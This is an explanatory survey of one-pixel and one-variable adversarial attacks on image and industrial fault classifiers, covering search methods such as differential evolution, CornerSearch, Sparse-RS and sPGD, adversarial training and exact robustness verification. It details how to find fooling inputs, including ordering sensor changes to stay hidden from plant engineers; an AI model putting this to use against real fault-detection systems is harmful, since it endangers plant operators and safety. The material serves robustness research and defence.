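# Adversarial training against one-pixel and one-variable attacks, and what it leaves exposed

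## One-pixel attacks, one-variable attacks and adversarial training

A one-pixel attack changes one pixel of an image to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A one-variable attack does the same to a model that takes measurements as input, such as sensor readings from a chemical plant, by changing one of the measurements. The altered inputs are adversarial examples, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines as inputs designed to force errors from a machine-learning system. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and trains it to classify the attacked inputs correctly.

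In one-pixel and one-variable attacks, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, not the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these as evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

The definition has to limit how much the attacker can change the input. Otherwise, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, and the classifier would be right to answer "truck". Researchers therefore state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose in advance. In some settings, only one kind of mistake matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where an attacker has reason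 to make a malicious program look harmless but probably not to make a harmless one look malicious.

A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output changes when each input number changes slightly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test for the worst case. A model that withstood every white-box attacker would also withstand every black-box one, because a white-box attacker can use any black-box attack. A model that withstands black-box attackers may still fail against white-box ones, so Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

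### Four ways to measure a change

Suppose an input has four numbers between 0 and 1, such as the grey pixel values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4). Here are three ways to alter it, with the size of each change under the four usual norms. The l0 norm counts the entries that differ, the l1 norm adds up the sizes of the differences, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single difference.

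| Altered input | Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | third pixel down by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.3) | every pixel up or down by 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2) | every pixel down by 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An attacker with a pixel budget of one may make only the change in the top row, while an attacker with an l-infinity limit of 0.1 may make only the change in the middle row. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a model that resists every change in one set is not guaranteed to resist those in the other.

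A tight limit on the l1 norm, which measures total change, doesn't guarantee that an attacker will change only a few pixels. The top and bottom rows have the same l1 norm, yet the bottom one changes every pixel. In *Sparse-PGD*, a paper on attacking and training with few-pixel changes, Zhong and Liu (2024) also argue against using l1 as a stand-in for l0 and in favour of limiting l0 directly. The drawback of an l0 limit is that the set of permitted changes is not convex. For example, a budget of one pixel allows a change to the first pixel or to the third, but the midpoint between those two changes alters both pixels and so exceeds the budget. Most attack methods and most of the theory were developed for l2 and l-infinity limits, where the permitted set is convex.

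### The original one-pixel attack

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) attacked three image classifiers, the All Convolutional Network, Network in Network and VGG16, by changing one pixel of each input image. All three classify the 32×32 colour images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The attack was black-box, using only the class probabilities that the network returned. It searched for the best pixel and colour by differential evolution, which combines earlier candidates to produce new ones.

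| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success, Kaggle copy | Attack success, original CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 85.6% | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 87.2% | 71.66% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 83.3% | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The last two columns come from experiments that differed in both their pictures and their counting. The Kaggle copy is a competition's test set of 300,000 pictures, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or already containing bad pixels. On it, Su and colleagues also attacked pictures that the network had misclassified, taking the network's answer as the true label. On the original test set, they retrained the networks to similar accuracy and attacked only pictures that the networks classified correctly. Each experiment used 500 random pictures per network for the untargeted attack. The famous success rate of about two thirds therefore comes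 from a set that includes altered pictures, and it counts attacks on pictures the network had already misclassified. For clean pictures that the network classified correctly, the rate is roughly a quarter to a third, which is still high for an attack that changes one pixel out of 1,024.

On ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in a thousand classes, the attack fooled the older network AlexNet on 16.04% of 105 pictures. This figure comes from the final text, which matches the 2019 journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*. In a February 2018 preprint, Su and colleagues had reported 41.22% on 600 pictures from a different part of the collection. People still quote both figures. According to the later text, how the photographs are resized can change the attack rate. The sample of 105 pictures is also small.

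A one-pixel change is small only in the l0 sense. In the Kaggle experiments, the attack changed the pixel by an average of 123 to 145 levels in each colour channel, on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate against the All Convolutional Network from 68.71% to 86.53%. A few-pixel attack with a pixel budget of k may change at most k pixels, each to any value.

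Less has been published since then than the fame of the result would suggest. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) searched for work from October 2017 to February 2026 and found 32 studies that met their criteria. They criticize the research for narrow datasets, too many toy benchmarks and inconsistent measures of success, and list the weaknesses of transformers, the newer family of networks, among the subjects that still need work.

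### One variable instead of one pixel

The idea behind the one-pixel attack also applies to inputs other than images. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) applied it to models that classify faults from a plant's sensor readings. Each input is a row of numbers, and the attacker may change one of them.

The two attacks are closely related but differ in size. A pixel in a colour image is three numbers, for red, green and blue. Zhong and Liu follow the common convention that a pixel counts as changed if any of the three has changed, so a one-pixel attack on a colour image may change three variables at once. Su and colleagues describe their attack geometrically as a step from the original picture along a single axis of the input space. This is exact for a grey image, but for a colour image the attacker can move within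 a three-dimensional box.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 variables, and each variable has 256 possible levels. A one-variable attacker therefore has fewer than 800,000 altered pictures to choose from, while a one-pixel attacker has about 17 billion. Every one-variable change is also a one-pixel change, so a model that resists all one-pixel changes also resists all one-variable changes. Testing a defence only on single-variable changes gives much less evidence that it resists changes to whole colour pixels.

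### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for model parameters that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the right one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

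Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, δ is the attacker's change, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes the threat model permits. For a few-pixel attack, S contains every change that touches at most k pixels and keeps all values in the valid range. For a one-variable attack, S contains every permitted change to a single entry of x.

The inner step of the formula, the maximum, is an attack. It searches for the permitted change to an input that most increases the current model's loss. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those worst cases. In practice, a developer alternates the two steps, attacking each input in a training batch and then updating the model on the attacked versions with their original labels. The next batch needs new attacks because the update has changed the model.

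If the loss were small for every permitted change, no permitted change could fool the model, and Mądry and colleagues rightly present this as the attraction of the formula. But nobody can try 17 billion altered versions of each picture at each update, so the inner step is always some faster search that may miss the worst case. A model trained against a poor search learns to resist the changes that the search finds, but may learn little about the rest.

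Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into inputs that the model already gets wrong and inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for a permitted change to carry them across. They show the trade-off with a toy problem in which the line from 0 to 1 is divided into narrow stripes with alternating labels, and the attacker can move a point by one stripe's width. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on clean points, but the attacker can fool it on all of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked.

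Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input, where f(x) is the model's output. The second compares the model's outputs on the attacked and clean inputs, without using the correct label. The weight 1/λ sets how much priority training gives to keeping those outputs similar. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues raised that weight from 0.1 to 5 and tested against attackers who could change every input value by up to 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. These results show the effect of the weight under l-infinity attacks, but they don't measure robustness to single-pixel attacks.

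### Reading a robust accuracy

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then finds a successful one-pixel change for 27 of those 90. The classifier still gets 63 of the 100 images right, so its robust accuracy under this attack is 63%. The attack success rate is 27 out of 90, or 30%, if one counts only the images the model originally got right. Some researchers divide by all 100 images and count the ten that were wrong from the start as successes, which gives 37%. Two papers can therefore report success rates this far apart even if their models are identical, so the denominator is the first thing to check.

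A second attack on the same 90 images breaks only 20, but 9 of those had survived the first attack. Together the two attacks have broken 36 images, which lowers the robust accuracy to 54% even though the model hasn't changed. A third attack could lower the figure again but couldn't raise it, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

One-pixel work shows how loose that limit can be. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) compared PyCT, a software-testing tool, with differential evolution on 500 pairs of model and image. Each method could change one pixel and had 900 seconds per pair. Differential evolution changed the label in 75 cases and PyCT in 300. Someone who had run only differential evolution would have concluded that 85% of the cases were safe, when at least 60% were not. Differential evolution also found 11 successes that PyCT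 missed, for a total of 311.

The same thing happens to adversarially trained models. One TRADES model from Zhang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 84.92%. Its accuracy was 81.58% under L-BFGS, an older optimisation attack, but only 56.61% under projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in small steps and pulls the result back inside the limit after each one.

A successful attack produces an altered input that anyone can check, but a failed attack may mean either that no such input exists or that the search was too weak to find it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. One common reason a search fails is gradient masking, where the model's gradients have become flat or misleading. An attack that follows them misses successful changes that another method could still find. To test whether published evaluations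 were strong enough, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, planted adversarial examples in modified copies of 13 published defences against l-infinity attacks and reran the original evaluations. Eleven of the 13 evaluations were too weak to pass.

Trying every possible change can prove that an input is safe, which matters more here than in most of the field. A small picture has nearly 800,000 possible one-variable changes, and if none of them succeeds, the picture is safe from one-variable attacks. There are usually too many possible changes to whole colour pixels to try them all, and for a sensor with a continuous scale, one can only try a fine grid of values.

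A developer who has trained a model on such attacks still needs to know whether the training stops an attacker who may change only one pixel or one variable, including an attacker with a better search than the one used in training, and what can still fool the model. Under Carlini and colleagues' rules, an attack outside the stated threat model, such as one with a larger pixel budget, does not count as breaking the defence, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within those limits.

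## How the worst pixel or variable is found

Adversarial training and robustness tests are only as good as the search for changes that fool the model. The difficulty of that search depends mostly on how many changes the threat model permits, so it helps to count them first.

### Counting the changes

There are about 17 billion ways to change one pixel of a 32×32 colour picture, because each of its 1,024 pixels can take about 16.8 million colours (256 × 256 × 256).

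The number of possible changes falls sharply if the attacker uses only the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue each have their lowest or highest value (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta). With one pixel, there are 1,024 positions and 8 colours, or 8,192 changes. With two pixels, there are 523,776 pairs of positions and 64 colour combinations for each, or 33.5 million changes. With three pixels, there are about 91 billion.

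| What the attacker changes | Values allowed | Possible changes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | lowest or highest | 6,144 | 0.06 seconds |
| One variable | any | 783,360 | 8 seconds |
| One pixel | 8 extreme colours | 8,192 | 0.08 seconds |
| One pixel | any colour | 17 billion | 2 days |
| Two pixels | 8 extreme colours | 33.5 million | 6 minutes |
| Three pixels | 8 extreme colours | 91 billion | 11 days |

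The times are for one picture, on a machine assumed for illustration to classify 100,000 pictures a second. At that speed, trying every extreme colour at one pixel is as practical as trying every value of one variable. Searching three pixels would take too long on a test set of thousands of pictures, even with extreme colours only.

### Why extreme colours may not be the worst

If the classifier were a linear function, the attacker would lose nothing by using only extreme values. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, work through an example with three inputs, each between −1 and 1:

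$$2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$$

At the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65) the function equals 3.95, and the attacker wants to make it as small as possible. Moving the first input to the end of its range lowers the function by at most 1.4, moving the second lowers it by 3, and moving the third lowers it by 11.55. An attacker who may change only one input therefore sets the third to −1, which brings the function down to −7.6. Because the function is linear, moving the third input only halfway would lower it by half as much.

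A neural network bends. Its usual building block, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and a few of these can make a score rise and then fall again as one pixel gets brighter. Suppose a wrong class's lead over the right one depends on the brightness v of a grey pixel as follows:

$$\max(0,\,v-0.3) - 2\max(0,\,v-0.6) - 0.2$$

The lead is −0.2 with a black pixel (v = 0) and −0.3 with a white one (v = 1), so the attack fails at both extremes. At v = 0.6 the lead is +0.1 and the classifier makes a mistake. The attack works only for values between 0.5 and 0.7, so a search that tries only black and white would wrongly report the pixel as safe.

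How often this happens in real networks is a separate question. It is sensible to try big changes first, and the strongest black-box searches for few-pixel attacks use only extreme colours. But even if all 8,192 extreme changes to a picture fail, one of the other 17 billion changes may succeed.

### Differential evolution

The original one-pixel attack searches the full range of colours. Su and colleagues describe each candidate change by the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search begins with 400 candidates at random positions. Their colours are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127, so they spread over the whole range.

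In each generation, the search produces one new candidate for each of the 400 places in the population:

$$x_i(g+1) = x_{r1}(g) + 0.5\,\big(x_{r2}(g) - x_{r3}(g)\big)$$

Here g is the number of the generation, and r1, r2 and r3 are three different candidates picked at random. For example, take these three:

- r1 = (10, 20, 200, 30, 90)
- r2 = (14, 8, 150, 100, 40)
- r3 = (6, 12, 70, 140, 60)

The difference between r2 and r3 is (8, −4, 80, −40, −20). Adding half of it to r1 gives (14, 18, 240, 10, 80), a bright red pixel at column 14, row 18. The size of each jump depends on these differences, so the search makes long jumps while the candidates are far apart and shorter ones as they gather around a few good pixels, without a preset schedule.

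The algorithm then compares each new candidate only with the old one at the same position in the population, and keeps the better of the two. The better candidate is the one that gives a higher probability to the class the attacker wants on CIFAR-10, or a lower probability to the correct class on ImageNet. Because each new candidate can replace only one old one, an early success can't immediately take over the whole population. Many versions of differential evolution also mix parts of the old and new candidates, a step called crossover, but Su and colleagues left it out.

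The search runs for at most 100 generations. In the targeted attacks on the Kaggle pictures, it stops early once the target class reaches a probability of 90%, and on ImageNet once the probability of the correct class falls below 5%. Both thresholds are well past the point where the label changes, so the search may keep querying the classifier after the label has changed.

A full run takes 400 queries for the first population and 400 for each of the 100 generations, or 40,400 in all. For the Kaggle pictures, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each picture, one for every wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any of them worked. That allows up to 363,600 queries per picture. Trying all the extreme colours takes 8,192 queries, and the same queries cover all nine targets because each one returns the probabilities of all ten classes.

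In return, differential evolution can search the colours in between, but it isn't guaranteed to find them. In the comparison with the testing tool PyCT, it changed the label in only a quarter as many cases. Part of the reason may be that its formula adds and subtracts pixel coordinates, which helps only if neighbouring pixels have similar effects on the classifier.

Morshed and colleagues find that differential evolution still dominates one-pixel research. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) introduces one of the newer alternatives, OPPSLA, which automatically writes a small program to guide the search. OPPSLA often needs about a tenth as many queries as earlier attacks. Its programs also transfer to other classifiers, while earlier one-pixel attacks start from scratch on every classifier and picture.

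### CornerSearch

CornerSearch, the black-box attack in Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), starts with the list of extreme changes. It is named after the eight corners of the cube of possible colours. It submits all 8,192 altered pictures to the classifier and stops if one changes the label. If only one pixel may be changed, the attack consists only of this search, and if it fails, no extreme colour at any position changes the label.

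When one pixel isn't enough, CornerSearch reuses the answers. For each wrong class, it sorts the 8,192 changes by how far each one moved that class ahead of the right one, or at least closer to it. It makes a further list for an untargeted attack, which uses whichever wrong class came closest. Then it combines changes from the top N of a list, choosing the one at rank i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

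With N = 100, each draw has a 1.99% chance of picking the top change and a 0.01% chance of picking the hundredth. Croce and Hein tried 1,000 combinations of two pixels from each list, then 1,000 of three, and so on up to 50. With ten classes, that is 10,000 pictures for each number of pixels and nearly half a million in total in the worst case. No combination depends on the result of an earlier one, so the classifier can process them in large batches.

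On the first 1,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, CornerSearch fooled a Network in Network classifier on 99.56% of the pictures the classifier had originally got right, changing a median of two pixels. The Pointwise Attack, an earlier black-box method, needed a median of three, and SparseFool, a white-box method, needed 12. The network was undefended, and these medians suggest that without adversarial training, few correct classifications survive an attack that can change 10 or 20 pixels.

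CornerSearch relies on the assumption that the pixels that do the most damage individually also do the most damage together. Two pixels might have no effect alone but change the label as a pair, and if both rank below the top 100, the attack never tries the pair.

It also needs more queries for larger images. A 224×224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the first step alone takes more than 400,000 queries.

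### Sparse-RS

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, drop the opening step and search at random. For a budget of k pixels, their attack works as follows:

1. Pick k positions at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Submit the picture and record the margin, which is the right class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class. A negative margin means that the classifier is wrong.
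3. Restore some of the k pixels to their original colours and change the same number of new ones, again with random extreme colours.
4. Keep the new version if the margin has fallen. Otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the label changes or the queries run out, usually after 10,000.

The number of pixels swapped in step 3 shrinks on a fixed schedule. In Zhong and Liu's tests with 20 pixels, it starts at 16, four fifths of the budget. The search explores with large swaps at first, then uses small ones to improve a nearly successful combination. It builds every version it submits to stay within the pixel budget, so the awkward shape of the permitted set doesn't matter.

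The attack works because it doesn't need the best k pixels, only k that are good enough. Croce and colleagues make this precise for a linear classifier with d inputs that are each 0 or 1. Suppose any k of the m most damaging inputs would do, and the search swaps one at a time. The expected number of queries is then less than

$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}$$

For 3,072 inputs, a budget of ten and 500 inputs that are damaging enough, the bound is about 270 queries. Measuring the effect of every input separately would take about 3,000. The result applies to real networks only roughly, and only in a small region where the network is close to linear. Changing a few pixels can move the input outside that region.

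Sparse-RS loses this advantage when it can change only one pixel, because each new attempt is then an independent random guess. In 10,000 queries, it would try only about 70% of the 8,192 extreme changes and repeat many of them. Trying all 8,192 in order would take fewer queries. Anyone testing a defence against one-pixel attacks should do this alongside Sparse-RS or instead of it.

Sparse-RS is very strong when it can change more pixels and the pictures are larger. Croce and colleagues attacked two undefended ImageNet classifiers by changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of each picture. The table gives the share of pictures that each classifier got wrong under attack, including those it already misclassified without the attack.

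| Attack | Access | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | black-box | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | black-box | 98.2% | 95.8% |

CornerSearch was allowed 600,000 queries and Sparse-RS 10,000, though Croce and colleagues could run CornerSearch on only 100 pictures instead of 500. Attacks without gradients rarely beat attacks that have them. PGD0, which Croce and Hein introduced alongside CornerSearch, takes a gradient step on the whole picture and then undoes the change everywhere except at the k pixels where it matters most. Undoing those changes can erase most of what the gradient step gained.

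Sparse-RS also has a version that changes individual variables instead of whole pixels. It treats each colour value as a separate grey pixel, so a 224×224 picture has about 150,000 variables, and it sets the ones it picks to 0 or 1. Changing 50 variables raised the error to 92.8% on VGG and 88.8% on ResNet, somewhat less than changing 50 whole pixels did.

A better search can show that a defence is weaker than it seemed. Two classifiers of handwritten digits, ABS and Binary ABS, had looked fairly robust to changes of 12 pixels, with errors of 31% and 23% under the Pointwise Attack. Gradients through these models take too much computation, so only black-box attacks were practical. Sparse-RS raised the errors to 55% and 51% on 100 test pictures.

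### Sparse-PGD

Random search needs many queries, and training can afford only a few for each picture. Sparse-PGD, or sPGD, uses gradients to choose both the pixels and their colours. Zhong and Liu write the change to the picture as a product:

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

The array p holds a proposed change for every colour value of every pixel. The mask m has one entry per pixel, which is 1 if the attack changes that pixel and 0 if not, and at most k entries can be 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so the proposals take effect only where the mask is 1. Zhong and Liu took this split into p and m from an earlier attack, SAIF, but changed how the two are updated.

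**Updating the values.** With the mask fixed, choosing colours is a familiar problem, since the only limit on p is that the altered picture must stay in the valid range. The attack computes the gradient of the loss, looks only at its sign, and moves each value a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss:

$$p \leftarrow \Pi\big(p + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_p)\big)$$

Here g_p is the gradient with respect to the values, α is the step size and Π clips values to the valid range. The default step is a quarter of the largest change the attack permits, so a few steps take a colour from one end of its range to the other. Unlike CornerSearch and Sparse-RS, the search can also stop at a colour in between.

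**Updating the mask.** A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, because there is nothing between "changed" and "unchanged". The attack therefore keeps a second array with an ordinary real number for each pixel, which acts as a score. It follows the gradient on these scores and gives a 1 to the k pixels with the highest ones:

$$\tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta\,\frac{g_{\tilde m}}{\lVert g_{\tilde m}\rVert_2}, \qquad m = \text{the } k \text{ largest entries of } \sigma(\tilde m)$$

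The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps numbers into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step equally long. For a 32×32 picture, the default step size β is 8.

The cut to the k largest entries has no usable gradient either, so Zhong and Liu leave it out when computing the direction:

$$g_{\tilde m} = \nabla_\delta L \odot p \odot \sigma'(\tilde m)$$

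This method estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack gave a pixel more weight. For each of the pixel's three colours, it multiplies the slope of the loss by the proposed change, then adds the results. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as it is at the current picture. But an attack on a few pixels can move a pixel across its whole range of values, and the slope may change along the way, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

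**Two gradients for the values**

Suppose a picture has four pixels, the budget is one pixel, and the scores are (0.2, 1.1, 0.9, −0.5). The mask selects the second pixel because it has the highest score. After the next step, the scores are (0.2, 1.0, 1.2, −0.4), so the attack moves to the third pixel and starts from the colour already stored for it.

When the attack switches to a pixel it has not tried before, that pixel's starting colour depends on which gradient the attack has been using. The projected version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so it improves only the colours of selected pixels, and the new pixel still has its random initial colour. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of the scores instead. Because the sigmoid is always positive and the update uses only the gradient's sign, in effect every pixel's proposed colour moves by a full step each time,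 including those the mask leaves out. The new pixel's colour has therefore already been updated, although the gradient came from a picture in which that pixel was unaltered. Zhong and Liu find that the projected version is better at improving the current choice of pixels and the unprojected version is better at exploring others.

**Random restarts.** Small changes in the scores usually don't change their order, so the mask stays the same. If the mask hasn't changed for three steps in a row and the attack hasn't succeeded, sPGD replaces all the scores with random ones but keeps the proposed colours.

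Zhong and Liu measured what each part of the attack contributes. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained with an l1 limit, changing at most 20 pixels per image. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Version of the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Values and mask kept apart | 58.0% |
| The same, with continuous scores for the mask | 33.9% |
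| The same, with random restarts as well | 18.1% |

By itself, splitting the change into values and a mask makes the attack weaker. The gain comes from the continuous scores and the restarts, so a simplified version that leaves these out may be weaker than the older attack.

### Combining the attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack

Gradients and random search fail on different pictures, so Zhong and Liu combine them in Sparse-AutoAttack, or sAA. It first runs sPGD with the unprojected gradient, then sPGD with the projected gradient, and finally Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 iterations each. All three are untargeted. A picture that one attack breaks counts as broken and does not go on to the next, which saves time without changing the result. (The paper's appendix speaks of five attacks but lists these three.)

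Results from two CIFAR-10 networks under 20-pixel attacks show the benefit of combining Sparse-RS with sPGD. The network adversarially trained with an l2 limit had a robust accuracy of 12.7% under Sparse-RS, 8.5% under the better version of sPGD, and 7.2% under the combination. The network trained with an l-infinity limit had 6.1%, 9.0% and 5.3%, respectively. Using only one kind of attack would have overestimated the robustness of at least one network. The gap between the two kinds of attack is far wider on models trained with sPGD itself.

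On one Tesla V100 graphics card, running sAA on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures took 148 minutes for a robust model. Sparse-RS alone took 59 minutes and each version of sPGD a little over 40, while CornerSearch took about ten hours. sAA takes longer on a robust model because the earlier attacks fail on most pictures, which then have to go through all three.

### Proving that no change works

To prove that a picture is safe, a verifier has to show that no permitted change, including a change to any intermediate colour, alters the classification. Researchers at the Technion in Israel have built exact verifiers for few-pixel attacks. Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented Calzone at the programming conference SPLASH (2023), and *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced a faster successor, CoVerD.

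Both build on tools that prove a network robust when a given set of pixels may take any colour. CoVerD uses one called GPUPoly, which starts with the range of each input and works through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. If these limits guarantee that the correct class scores higher than every other class, the network is proven robust for that set of pixels. This single calculation covers infinitely many colours.

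Checking every small set of pixels separately is difficult because there are so many. A handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, which make about 307,000 pairs, 80 million triples and 316 trillion sets of six. The verifier therefore checks larger sets. If no change to a set of 50 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any two, three or six of those 50 can alter it either, so the verifier needs only enough large sets for every small one to lie inside at least one of them.

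Suppose a picture has seven pixels and the attacker may change two. There are 21 pairs. These seven sets of three contain all of them:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Seven successful checks then replace 21. Mathematicians call such a collection of sets a covering design, and it reduces the number of checks much more when the pictures and sets are larger.

Larger sets of pixels are also harder to prove safe. GPUPoly may fail to prove a set safe because a successful attack exists, because the label changes only when more pixels change than the budget permits, or because the bounds it computes are too loose. CoVerD then retries with smaller sets, and an exact solver checks those that remain unproven. CoVerD may call GPUPoly a million times for a single picture.

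Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tightened the limits by applying the pixel budget within each set. In their linear example, where the function starts at 3.95, GPUPoly's original method lets all three inputs change and gives a lower limit of −12. If the attacker may change only two, the true minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. In the small network built around this function, that raises the lower limit on the final output from −1 to 0.05. The new limit proves that the output can't be negative, which the original limit left undecided.

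They also tried replacing the pixel budget with a stretched l1 limit. In high dimensions, its volume is almost the same as that of the smallest convex set containing all the permitted changes. It still gave a much worse bound in the example, −19.15, because it lets the attacker use the budget for two inputs on one of them and push that input far outside its valid range.

On CoVerD's hardest test cases, the tighter limits made verification between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster. Verification still takes a lot of computation, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used eight A100 graphics processors with a time limit of five hours per picture, which some pictures reached. CoVerD's tests go up to six changed pixels, on fairly small networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10.

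Exact answers are much easier to get when only one pixel can change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen ran Calzone on the first 100 test pictures for each of eight networks. The one CIFAR-10 network classified 70 correctly, and for 61 of those, changing any one pixel to any colour left the classification correct. Its robust accuracy on this sample is therefore exactly 61%, and no new one-pixel attack can lower it. Each of the five MNIST networks classified between 94 and 99 pictures correctly, and one-pixel attacks succeeded on between one and five of those. For the two Fashion-MNIST networks, attacks succeeded on eight of 83 and three of 86 correctly classified pictures.

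Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen could not prove any of those 61 CIFAR-10 pictures safe when they applied the tighter limits to all the pixels at once. Splitting the picture into sets of pixels makes the proofs possible, even for a single changed pixel.

The same mathematics applies to other inputs with a bounded range, including sensor readings. A verifier covers each reading's whole continuous range, including the values between those a grid would test. For a one-variable attack, it can check each reading separately, so a model with 50 sensors would need at most 50 checks per input before any splitting or exact solving.

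## Training fault classifiers and other tabular models on one-variable attacks

A sensor-data classifier has far fewer inputs than an image classifier, so a developer can search for one-variable attacks more thoroughly and might expect to train against them more easily. Zhuo and colleagues, who named the one-variable attack, built an attack and a defence for two industrial datasets.

The first dataset comes from the Tennessee-Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard test of fault detection. Each sample has 52 variables, such as flows, pressures and temperatures. The classifier decides which of 21 faults has occurred, or whether the plant is running normally. The second dataset covers 1,941 steel plates with seven types of defect. It has 27 measurements for each plate, many taken from images of the surface. Zhuo and colleagues rescaled every variable to run from 0 to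 1 and kept 30% of the samples for testing.

The attacks targeted three kinds of classifier, all of which made many mistakes even without an attacker. A deep neural network was the most accurate, at 75.8% on the chemical plant data and 78.4% on the steel plate data. A support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies a sample by the labels of the most similar training samples, reached only 56% to 57% on the plant data and about 69% on the steel data.

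### How the attack picks a variable

The attack is black-box. It changes one variable within a set limit and tries another if the label stays the same. Zhuo and colleagues usually state the limit as a percentage of the variable's rescaled value, so at 10% a reading of 0.6 can change by up to 0.06 and a reading of 0.05 by up to 0.005.

The order in which the attack tries the variables is meant to hide it from people. Engineers often view plant data as a plot that compresses all the variables into two or three coordinates, and an altered sample that lands far from the others would look suspicious. The attack therefore starts with the variables that move the plotted point least. For each variable it computes

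$$v_j = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

where x_j is the variable and z_i is one of the plot's coordinates. The Jacobian matrix is the table of all these slopes, and v_j adds up the sizes of the slopes in one column. Suppose the first variable has slopes of 0.7 and −0.5 and the second has slopes of 0.1 and 0.05. Their totals are 1.2 and 0.15, so the attack tries the second variable first.

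On a principal component analysis plot of the plant data, the attack moved the plotted point by an average of 0.0068 with this order and 0.1095 with a random order. The Jacobian describes the plot, not the classifier, so this order makes the attack harder to see but no stronger. Zhuo and colleagues used a random order when they measured success rates.

### How often one variable is enough

With a 10% limit, the attack fooled the plant's neural network on 36.5% of the samples that the network had classified correctly. With a 20% limit, it fooled the network on 62.6% of them. Since the network's clean accuracy was 75.8%, its robust accuracy was about 48% at the 10% limit and 28% at the 20% limit. The attack succeeded somewhat less often against the other two classifiers, but their clean accuracy was lower.

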